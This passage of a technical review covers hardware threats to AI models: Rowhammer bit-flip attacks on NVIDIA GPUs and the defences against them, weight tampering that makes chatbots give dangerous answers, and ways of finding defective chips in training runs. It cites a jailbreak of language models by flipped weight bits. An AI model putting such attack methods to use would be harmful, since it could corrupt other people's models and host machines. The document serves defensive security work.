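Later attacks targeted page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory. In 2026, two teams independently corrupted these tables on NVIDIA cards and gained access to all of the host's memory. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, notes that both attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, work only if the IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is a circuit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, and it is off by default in many machines. Another attack, GPUBreach, took over the host even with the IOMMU on.

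An attacker taking control of the host is worse than a flipped weight, because the attacker can then rewrite the weights, the stored digest and the program that compares them.

Error correction stopped all four of these attacks, because they caused too few flips for two to land in the same protected word. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, caused far more:

| Attack | Card | Flips per GB, error correction off |
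|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

The paper's headline figure of 23,500 times more flips comes from comparing two different cards. On the A6000 alone, GPUThor caused about 7,000 times as many flips as GPUHammer and 150 times as many as GDDRHammer.

The researchers then switched on error correction on the A6000. The attack caused about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until it was reset. If recovery takes 0.3 hours, as in one study of cloud GPUs, the machine is out of service almost a quarter of the time.

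Error correction also failed to protect the host. The campaign produced 94 double flips, which the GPU detected, and one triple flip, which it didn't. The triple flip was enough to take over the host. Some of the double flips were also enough if the IOMMU was off, because the GPU lets programs run for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an error. Preparation took about four days, and the attack took under two minutes.

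An attack like this can also look like worn-out hardware. After nine uncorrectable errors in one memory bank, NVIDIA's software marks the card as eligible for replacement, and the A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. An operator who quarantines a card should check which customer was using it. If the replacement also starts to fail while the same customer is using it, an attack is more likely than a second bad card.

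The researchers told NVIDIA about the attack in April 2026, and NVIDIA updated its guidance in August. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among scientists, passed the guidance on to its members and noted that the attack had no entry in the public list of software vulnerabilities.

### The October 2026 research

On 29 October 2026, CNN reported that attackers could tamper with AI hardware to make chatbots give dangerous answers. The story, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), was based on *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a report by the security company Eclypsium. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the work as a partnership with NVIDIA.

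Eclypsium gave two demonstrations on an NVIDIA platform, according to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026). In one, changing a model's weights raised the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. The company says such an attack takes less than a minute, that users notice nothing, and that other makers' hardware is also vulnerable. Two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings.

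This attack assumes much more access than the Rowhammer work does. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the report as saying that a "sufficiently privileged component" can change the weights in memory after the usual verification. The attacker must already have broken into such a component, which could be the operating system, a driver, firmware or a management processor, and can then write any weights they like. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, identifies the host machine as the easiest target.

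The research therefore gives little evidence of how easy it is to break in. It shows what an attacker can do afterwards, and that checking a model only when it loads doesn't protect it. GPUThor makes the assumption more plausible for some machines, since it lets an attacker who has permission to run a GPU program take control of the host.

### Error correction and refresh

On cards with GDDR6 memory, error correction uses some of the memory and slows programs. On the A6000, it uses 6.5% of the memory, or about 3 GB, and it slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10% in the *GPUHammer* tests. Cloud customers can't always switch it on. The provider of three of the cards in the GPUThor study didn't let the researchers do so.

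It is still worth using because it stops the weaker attacks completely and raises an alarm for most errors caused by the stronger one. Stronger codes, such as the Chipkill codes in some servers, would correct more flips but need more memory and bandwidth.

Operators can also watch the count of corrected errors, since a sudden rise can mean that someone is preparing an attack. Lin and colleagues warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The GPU's record of retired memory rows misses silent errors, because only detected errors add to it.

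Refresh measures act before a bit flips. Many memory chips already refresh the neighbours of heavily used rows, but they track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have found ways around this. A newer method, per-row activation counting, gives every row its own counter. On the A6000, the first flip needed at least 12,300 accesses to one row, so a chip that refreshed the neighbours well before that count would prevent it. Another method, refresh management, gives the memory extra time for such refreshes when a program accesses it heavily. Both methods have to be built into the memory or its controller, so an operator can get them only by buying different hardware.

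### Separating customers

The attack on weights in *GPUHammer* works only if the attacker's and the victim's data share a memory bank. An operator can prevent this by giving each customer a whole GPU, or by using NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature to give customers on the same card separate memory channels. The operator loses some flexibility but doesn't need new error-correcting codes or memory chips.

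Separating users on the GPU doesn't protect the host. The GPUThor takeover, which worked with error correction on, assumed a single user on the card, so a customer with their own GPU could still attack a host that also serves others. Enabling the IOMMU blocks only some of these attacks.

Confidential computing goes further and tries to stop the host's own software from accessing a customer's data. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the platform operator must keep the service available but must not obtain unencrypted weights or decrypted memory. This addresses the kind of access Eclypsium assumed. The customer then has to trust the provider of the confidential-computing software to implement it correctly and patch it.

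### Digests that an attacker can't imitate

A simple checksum is designed to catch accidental errors. Suppose the checksum is the exclusive-or of all the weights, and two of them are 0101 and 1001. Those two combine to 1100. If the top bit flips in both, they become 1101 and 0001, which still combine to 1100, so the checksum does not change. Two random flips rarely cancel like this, but an attacker can choose flips that do. An attacker who can write to memory directly can change any bit, but a Rowhammer attacker can flip only the bits that happen to be weak, so even a simple checksum would often catch a Rowhammer attack.

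A cryptographic hash rules this out, but the attacker can still replace the stored digest. A keyed digest also depends on a secret key, so the attacker can't compute a valid one for altered weights without the key. The keyed digest helps only if the key and the comparison are out of the attacker's reach. If both are on the host, an attacker who controls the host can read the key or make the checking program report success.

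A separate machine should therefore make the comparison. It should send a new random number each time and require the accelerator to include it in the digest, so that the attacker can't reuse an old correct digest. This can still fail if the attacker keeps a clean copy of the weights and computes the digest from that. To prevent this, the accelerator needs protected hardware that computes the digest from the weights in use and signs it.

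### How often to check

The 50 attempts on each model in *GPUHammer* took about 30 minutes, or 36 seconds per attempt. Eight attempts take about five minutes, so an hourly check would come much too late. A check every 30 seconds would usually find an early flip that did little harm, and the operator could remove the attacker before a more harmful flip occurred. Hashing 140 GB of weights this often at 200 GB/s would take about 2.3% of the server's time.

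The preparation is harder to notice, because the attacker can look for weak bits in their own memory without changing anyone's weights.

An attacker with direct access could also change the weights, wait for one particular answer and restore them before the next check. Regular checks make this easy to time, so they should come at random moments. If checks are instantaneous and come once every *m* seconds on average, the chance of catching a change that lasts *t* seconds is

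1 − e^(−t/m)

With one check per minute on average, a change to the weights that lasts five minutes has a 99.3% chance of being caught, but one that lasts ten seconds has only a 15% chance. Frequent checks limit how long an attack can last, but they can't guarantee that no answer came from altered weights.

### Why a budget for random faults doesn't cover an attacker

A FIT rate describes how often something happens by chance. GPUThor caused one uncorrectable error per hour on a working card, which is a rate of one billion FIT. Testing that card under normal use would not have predicted this, because the rate depends on who is running programs on the card.

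Coverage has the same weakness. If a mechanism handles 99% of random failures, an attacker will look for the 1% it misses. Redundancy can also fail, because an attacker can alter the same weight on two computers, and their matching answers will pass the comparison. Random faults rarely affect both computers at once.

Fault injection with random flips is also likely to miss the few bits that an attacker would choose. Flipping those bits can make a model do what the attacker wants, whereas random faults usually just make it perform worse. Lin and colleagues cite *PrisonBreak* (2025), which studies jailbreaking language models (making them ignore their safety training) with at most 25 chosen flips.

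The assurance case therefore needs a separate claim about attackers, which states what access they are assumed to have:

| Attacker's access | What researchers demonstrated | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Runs programs on the victim's GPU, error correction off | Image classifiers reduced to guessing | Error correction, separate GPUs |
| Runs programs on a GPU, error correction on | Hourly crashes and control of the host | Better refresh measures, stronger codes |
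| Controls host software or firmware | Answers changed in a chosen direction | Confidential computing, digests checked elsewhere |

Evidence that weights are protected against deliberately caused bit flips comes from attempts to break the system and from a review of who can run code on it. Running healthy chips for millions of hours does not add to that evidence.

### How serious is the risk?

Researchers who developed these attacks consider them practical. Lin and colleagues call error correction an insecure defence for GPUs and point out that the flip rates on their cards approach those of attacks on ordinary computer memory. Eclypsium's chief executive argues that nobody can trust a model without trusting the infrastructure it runs on. The company sells products that check such infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

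NVIDIA has stressed how much an attack requires. 何 reports that a company spokesperson, responding to Eclypsium, said the industry already knew of these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. The researchers also found hardware on which their attacks failed. *GPUHammer* caused no flips on the A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM, and GPUThor caused none on the HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 cards tested. According to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, the users most at risk are those who manage cloud services, rather than people with a GPU at home or in an office.

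The researchers have the better case for GDDR6 cards of the tested generation that strangers can use, and an operator should treat such a card as unsafe for anyone else's model. Rowhammer looks like a small risk at present for a single-customer data-centre accelerator with HBM. The evidence for this is a few cards that resisted attacks designed for other memory, and their built-in error correction may have hidden single flips. The number of flips that attacks caused on the A6000 grew about 7,000-fold in just over a year, so the failure of one attack is weak evidence that the next will fail.

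Researchers have flipped bits in phone memory, but an attacker first has to get a program onto the phone or the car's computer. A car maker can make that much harder by keeping passengers' apps off the computer that drives the car.

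## Finding defective chips in training runs

An error during training can change the model itself, whereas an error in a deployed model usually spoils one answer. Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of text and the software calculates the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the text. The backward pass then calculates gradients. A weight gradient gives the direction and amount by which to change a weight to reduce the loss. Finally, a program called the optimiser changes the weights.

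A wrong activation (an intermediate value in the forward pass) disappears after the training step, but a wrong weight gradient changes the stored weights. A digest can't detect this error because it only confirms that the weights haven't changed since they were saved, even if they were already wrong then.

Large training runs also spread the error. Many groups of GPUs each hold a copy of the model and process a different part of the batch, then average their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. Suppose four copies calculate gradients of 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for a weight of 0.5. The average is 0.2, and with a step size of 0.1 the weight becomes 0.48. If a fault turns the 0.3 into 30.3, the average is 7.7 and the weight becomes −0.27 in every copy, so comparing the copies' weights doesn't reveal the fault.

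### Training on machines known to be defective

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues trained language models on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each one with a healthy machine that ran exactly the same calculations, so any difference came from the defect. In one experiment, they replaced the defective machine's results with the healthy machine's after each block of layers, so they could measure each block's errors separately. In another, they corrected only the weights after each step, and in a third, they let the errors accumulate.

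Three of the machines made no errors in the first experiment, while the worst got 2.9% of the attention values in the forward pass wrong. One machine sometimes returned values trillions of times too large. But the error in a step's gradients never exceeded 5.1% of their total size.

When the errors accumulated during pre-training, the loss was almost identical on all the machines, but the weights drifted steadily from those on the healthy machines. The drift was about as fast on most machines, although their error rates differed greatly. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error pushes training onto a different path and that training then widens the gap by itself. Shuffling the training data differently also leads to different weights, so drift alone doesn't prove that a model is worse.

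They also fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter model on question-answering tasks. Most of the models trained on defective machines did as well as those trained on healthy ones, and their answers differed from the healthy models' answers no more than if the order of the training data had changed. But on one reading test, a defective machine's loss jumped near the end of training, and the finished model scored 0% instead of 90.79%. On other machines the loss jumped earlier, and the model recovered before training ended.

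These experiments could overstate the danger because each model trained entirely on one defective machine, whereas a large run has thousands of healthy GPUs to dilute the errors. They could also understate it because the frequent comparisons slowed the machines and made some defects appear less often. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, another study on real defective hardware, found that the harm depends strongly on how stable the training is, and reported NaN values during the training of larger models.

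A model may adapt to a faulty chip. Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues (2025), in *ML Accelerator Reliability*, simulated a stuck bit while training AlexNet, an image classifier. With the fault present, accuracy on the training images looked normal. When they removed the fault for testing, the model's accuracy on new images kept falling as training continued, while a model trained without the fault reached about 79%. This is an early result for one small network, but it is a good reason to test a finished model on different hardware from the machines that trained it.

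### What simulated faults show

Simulations let researchers choose where an error occurs. Tyagi and colleagues reproduced the error patterns from their simulated H100 on one of 16 GPUs training small GPT-2 models. They completed 7,664 training runs, each with a single defect active in a chosen share of the steps.

Depending on the number format and model, 57–76% of runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of the fault-free value. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Defects active in up to 1% of training steps did no measurable harm, and damage began when they were active in 5% of steps. Defects that appeared early in training did more damage than later ones. With FP16 and a defect active in every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but 5% of runs ended at about 192 or worse.

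The number format affected how the smaller model failed:

| Format | Runs that crashed | Runs that finished with a changed perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| BF16 | 26.9% | 6.3% |
| FP8 | 41.9% | 0.5% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because perplexity varied least in its runs, but those runs also crashed most often. An operator looking for defective chips might still prefer FP8, since a crash is hard to overlook.

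They also tested the common safeguard of skipping the weight update when the loss is NaN or infinite. It turned many crashes into brief disturbances, but some FP16 runs still ended with a perplexity far above normal. Even models whose perplexity looked normal sometimes did worse on language tests.

Surprisingly, faults in weight gradients did little harm. At comparable fault rates, faults in the forward pass, or in the gradients that pass from one layer to the next, caused crashes in about 60% of runs. The researchers attribute the tolerance of weight-gradient faults to averaging across GPUs and to the optimiser's momentum, which blends each gradient with earlier ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because errors in the forward pass also reach the weights through averaged gradients. The number of weights affected probably matters too. A wrong weight gradient affects only one layer,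 while a wrong activation can spoil the gradients of many layers before the software discards it.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found almost the opposite for the forward pass. They trained models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on one GPU and flipped single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. Faults in the forward pass rarely affected the final loss, while faults in the backward pass often caused lasting increases. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect.

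Most training programs use gradient clipping, which scales down all the gradients when their total size exceeds a limit. This contains most spikes, but if one gradient makes the total infinite, the program divides by infinity and sets every gradient to zero, which wastes that step's work on all the GPUs. Without clipping, one huge gradient can make the optimiser's running average of squared gradients infinite. The optimiser then stops changing the affected weights, and training stalls.

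The loss depended heavily on how often faults occurred. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model had a loss of 4.30 both without faults and with a fault in one step in 1,000. The loss was 4.33 with a fault in one step in 100, 4.77 with one in ten, and 7.38 with a fault in every step.

Altenbernd and colleagues then tested a program that checks for sudden jumps in the size of the weight changes, taking jumps in the gradients into account, and repeats suspicious steps. In the largest model, faults raised the final loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and repeating the suspicious steps brought it back to 3.26. The check added about 1% to the running time. Without it, each fault set training back by roughly 30 to 40 steps. But they switched the faults off during each repeat, so the test doesn't show what happens when a defective chip makes another error during the repeat.

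### Errors that hardly change the loss

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of transient faults in different parts of a language model. Attention uses numbers called queries and keys to calculate how much weight to give each earlier token. In the forward pass, errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage. Errors in most other parts caused larger jumps in the loss that faded. In the backward pass, the location of the error made little difference.

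The protection works differently in the two passes. It calculates the queries and keys twice and compares fingerprints of the results. In a few layers, it also checks whether values on one GPU grow much more than on the others.

For the backward pass, it multiplies the loss by 2^15 before calculating the gradients and divides them by 2^15 afterwards. Consider a BF16 gradient of 2^−20, which has a stored exponent of 107, or 01101011. Flipping the fourth bit from the left adds 16 to the exponent and makes the gradient 65,536 times larger. After scaling, the exponent is 122, or 01111010, and the same flip makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, which usually does much less harm. The top exponent bit is still 0, so scaling doesn't protect against a flip in that bit.

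In tests on two models with at most about 1 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues' method kept the final loss within 0.001 of the fault-free value and added 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time. Looking for loss spikes or NaN values gave almost no protection against small faults. The detector from Altenbernd and colleagues removed between a third and two-fifths of the lasting increase in loss, with an overhead of 11–12%, far above the 1% that Altenbernd and colleagues reported. But Xia and colleagues also designed the test faults, which favours their method. The method can also miss permanent defects, because the second calculation runs on the same chip.

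The three simulations used quite different faults:

| Study | Simulated fault | Effect in the forward pass | Effect in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyagi and colleagues | Recurring hardware error patterns on one of 16 GPUs | Often severe | Severe, except in weight gradients |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Recurring single-bit flips in matrix inputs on one GPU | Mostly mild | Often severe |
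| Xia and colleagues | Transient faults, each flipping four bits in 10 to 100,000 values | Lasting in queries and keys, mostly brief elsewhere | Severe almost everywhere |

The studies probably disagree about the forward pass largely because some faults corrupt more values than others. A single flipped bit in an input corrupts far fewer values than a defect that damages a whole row of a matrix. The studies agree that weights can change while the loss looks normal, so an operator can't rely on the loss curve to find defective chips.

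### Twenty-three defective GPUs at ByteDance

In a real training run, nobody knows in advance which chips are defective, if any. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 GPUs with confirmed defects from ByteDance's clusters. Tests based on real training work had exposed ten of them, and the other 13 had disrupted training jobs. Of these cases, 25% were found before deployment, 25% within two months, 10% within six months and 40% at around one year. Once a GPU began making errors, it typically made them more often over time.

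In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss jumped in runs 1 and 2, but runs 3 and 4 were normal. It jumped again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at different steps. A software bug would typically cause failures at the same step each time, so the engineers stopped the training, took the suspect machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective.

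Whether a defect appeared depended on the kernel, the small GPU program that performs one operation. Ordinary matrix multiplication exposed the first error on only four of the 23 GPUs. Four more failed first in a mixture-of-experts kernel, three in attention, and the other 12 in six other kernel types.

The number format mattered too. Zheng and colleagues tested the four GPUs that had failed in matrix multiplication:

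| GPU | FP32 | FP64 | BF16 | FP16 | TF32 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |

A burn-in that multiplied only BF16 or FP16 matrices, the formats most common in training, would have passed all four. Some GPUs also failed only when the inputs fell within certain ranges, and one made errors smaller than 0.001. The usual monitoring didn't help because clock speeds, temperatures, error registers and memory error counts looked the same as on healthy GPUs.

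When engineers repeated the work that had raised an alarm, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million repeats. Rare errors take a great deal of computing to trace by rerunning training. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a defect visibly disturbs the loss once in 10,000 steps, finding it this way takes almost three times as much computing as the whole training run.

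### How SDCHunter finds the GPU

ByteDance's diagnosis system, SDCHunter, reruns the real training work and compares results between GPUs. For this comparison to work, healthy GPUs must give identical bits, so ByteDance fixes the random seeds, the kernels and the order in which GPUs exchange and add numbers. It uses these settings in normal training as well as in diagnosis, and measured an effect on speed of less than 0.01%. The settings also reduced debugging time by 70%, because engineers could reproduce any problem exactly.

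After an alarm, the diagnosis works as follows:

1. SDCHunter loads the latest checkpoint and divides the cluster into two replicas, each with half of the model copies.
2. Both replicas process the same batches. Each model copy is split into pipeline stages on different GPUs, and SDCHunter computes digests of the values that pass between stages.
3. If the digests differ and there is no majority, a third replica on spare healthy machines shows which result is wrong.
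4. SDCHunter removes the suspect group of machines, and training resumes from the latest verified checkpoint.
5. Away from the main job, the suspect group and a healthy group repeat the faulty step. SDCHunter compares digests layer by layer to find the first wrong result and the GPU that produced it.
6. Engineers run the vendor's tests on that GPU. If it passes, they repeat the recorded work many times to reproduce the error.

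Suppose a cluster of 1,024 GPUs holds 64 copies of a model, each split into four stages of four GPUs. The digests between stages narrow the search to four GPUs, and only the later comparison has to examine every layer.

Computing digests after every kernel from the start would add 684% to the running time. It can also hide the fault, because heavy monitoring changes the timing inside the chip. The error rate on two defective GPUs fell when the researchers added such monitoring. Replaying the job on a smaller cluster doesn't work well, because the software then uses different kernels. In one test, changing from 64 to 128 GPUs altered the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

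The first comparison takes fewer than 100 training steps, and training can resume within an hour. SDCHunter added less than 4% to the running time in tests on 128 and 512 GPUs. By the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper, SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs. They report that confirming offline that a GPU is defective also takes less than an hour. A 95% chance of seeing one of the rarest errors within an hour would require more than 80,000 repeats per second.

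### Does it really find every defective GPU?

Zheng and colleagues report how many confirmed defective GPUs each method detected, and how many faults some of the methods detected when the researchers deliberately changed values during training:

| Method | Confirmed defective GPUs | Injected faults |
|---|---|---|
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% |
| Limits on the optimiser's stored values | 50% | 33% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs that expose errors | 37.5% | – |
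| The vendor's hardware tools | 30% | – |
| Monitoring of loss and gradients | 25% | 16–17% |
| GPU-Burn, a common stress test | 20% | – |
| Hardware Sentinel, applied to GPUs | 17.5% | – |

The 100% figure is close to true by definition, because it covers only GPUs already confirmed as defective, and SDCHunter itself identified the 40 GPUs. A defective GPU that every method missed would not be counted. The 91% figure is better evidence because the researchers knew how many faults they had introduced, although changing values in software may not imitate real defects well.

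The comparison is biased against the vendor's tools, because GPUs that fail standard tests before deployment never reach a training job. The GPUs that remain are the ones such tests tend to miss. Lei and colleagues give this explanation for why the vendor's tests detected only two of their eight defective machines, compared with about 70% in another study. The low figures are good evidence that a GPU can pass a stress test and still be defective, but they don't show that burn-in tests are useless.

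SDCHunter also starts only after something looks wrong. Of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues found, only three caused a visible failure such as a NaN loss. A system that runs only after such failures would probably have missed the other 15.

### Checking while training runs

Lei and colleagues found those incidents with AEGIS, another ByteDance system, which checks calculations continuously. Where a training program already recalculates intermediate values, AEGIS compares fingerprints of the two results, and any difference reveals an error. It checks a sample of other calculations with checksums and repeats any that look suspicious, mostly while the GPU is waiting for data.

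The exact comparisons found 12 incidents, and the checksums and related warnings found six. AEGIS adds up its checksums in FP32 before the GPU rounds the result to BF16, so they can detect errors about 10,000 times smaller than checksums of the rounded results can. No incident was traced using checksums of the rounded results. Together, these checks slowed training by only 0.86%, partly because AEGIS checks only some calculations. It is known to have missed one faulty GPU, whose error occurred outside the layers it checks.

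Thirteen of the incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, after operators had removed the faulty GPUs. One fault was in a GPU's high-bandwidth memory, where a single flipped bit got past error correction without triggering an alarm, so the presence of error correction isn't enough to rule out memory as the source of a fault.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training on several pods of 8,960 TPUs. The system checks for defective chips whenever a step's measurements look suspicious, rather than continuously or only after a visible failure. It immediately repeats the step and compares checksums of intermediate results from each device. It usually takes a few minutes to identify a chip that has started to make intermittent errors, which could take many hours in earlier large runs.

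The system repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats involved real hardware corruption. In 100,000 steps, that would be about 250 repeats and 15 confirmed errors. The other repeats were unnecessary, but they took little time compared with searching for a defective chip days later.

The 6% doesn't show how many errors the system missed, because the system repeats only steps that look suspicious. It can also miss errors that recur identically when the same chip repeats its part of the step. SDCHunter avoids this problem by comparing different GPUs.

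### What to do after an alarm

As *Silent data corruption* explains, the usual first response to an anomaly is to restore a checkpoint and repeat the calculation. If the anomaly returns at the same step, the cause may be a software bug or unusual data, but if it doesn't, an intermittent hardware fault becomes more likely.

The operator should pause the job and any automatic deletion of old checkpoints, because the newest checkpoints may be corrupted. The operator should also save the batch, software version and settings, which are needed for an exact replay.

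Engineers can at first isolate a fault by removing the smallest group of machines that must contain it. Training can then continue while they look for the exact chip. Google's system can drop a failed group of TPUs and continue training on the rest. This loses tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, and training runs at about 97% of its normal speed until the group recovers. The investigation should continue even if a restart seems to clear the fault. At ByteDance, one GPU with a memory fault passed every offline test after a reboot, but the fault came back a month later.

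After detecting an error, the training job has to go back to a state from before it occurred. How far back depends on how long the error went unnoticed. If the system detects the error immediately and still has the weights from before the step, it only has to repeat that step. Monitoring the loss is much slower, taking 127 steps on average to reveal a fault in the injection tests by Zheng and colleagues. If the delay is always 127 steps and the job saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, the newest checkpoint is always corrupted, and the one before it is corrupted about a quarter of the time. With a delay of three steps, the newest checkpoint is corrupted about 3% of the time.

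The chip may also have made errors before the one that was detected. Lei and colleagues saw errors recur on the same GPU at intervals ranging from seconds to days. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a defect visibly disturbs the loss once in 10,000 steps, it corrupts at least ten checkpoints. Without evidence to the contrary, any checkpoint saved since the suspect chip joined the job could be corrupted.

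**Replaying training can show which checkpoints to trust.** If training is deterministic, the operator can load a trusted checkpoint on healthy machines, replay the steps up to the next checkpoint and compare the weights. If every bit matches, the later checkpoint is also good. If not, the operator should discard it and continue from the replayed weights. Replaying takes as much computing as repeating the training, but different machines can replay several intervals between checkpoints at once. The newest checkpoint is trustworthy only if every interval since the last trusted one matches.

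If exact replay is impossible, the operator has to choose between discarding the doubtful work and testing the model. The results from Ma and colleagues suggest that a model with some corrupted updates is often as good as any other. But a normal loss and a good score on the machines that trained the model are both weak evidence of this, so the tests should run on healthy hardware and cover the tasks the model will perform. Someone who has to show that the hardware added no faults should go back to the last trusted checkpoint, because a model can score well even if its weights differ from those a healthy machine would have produced.
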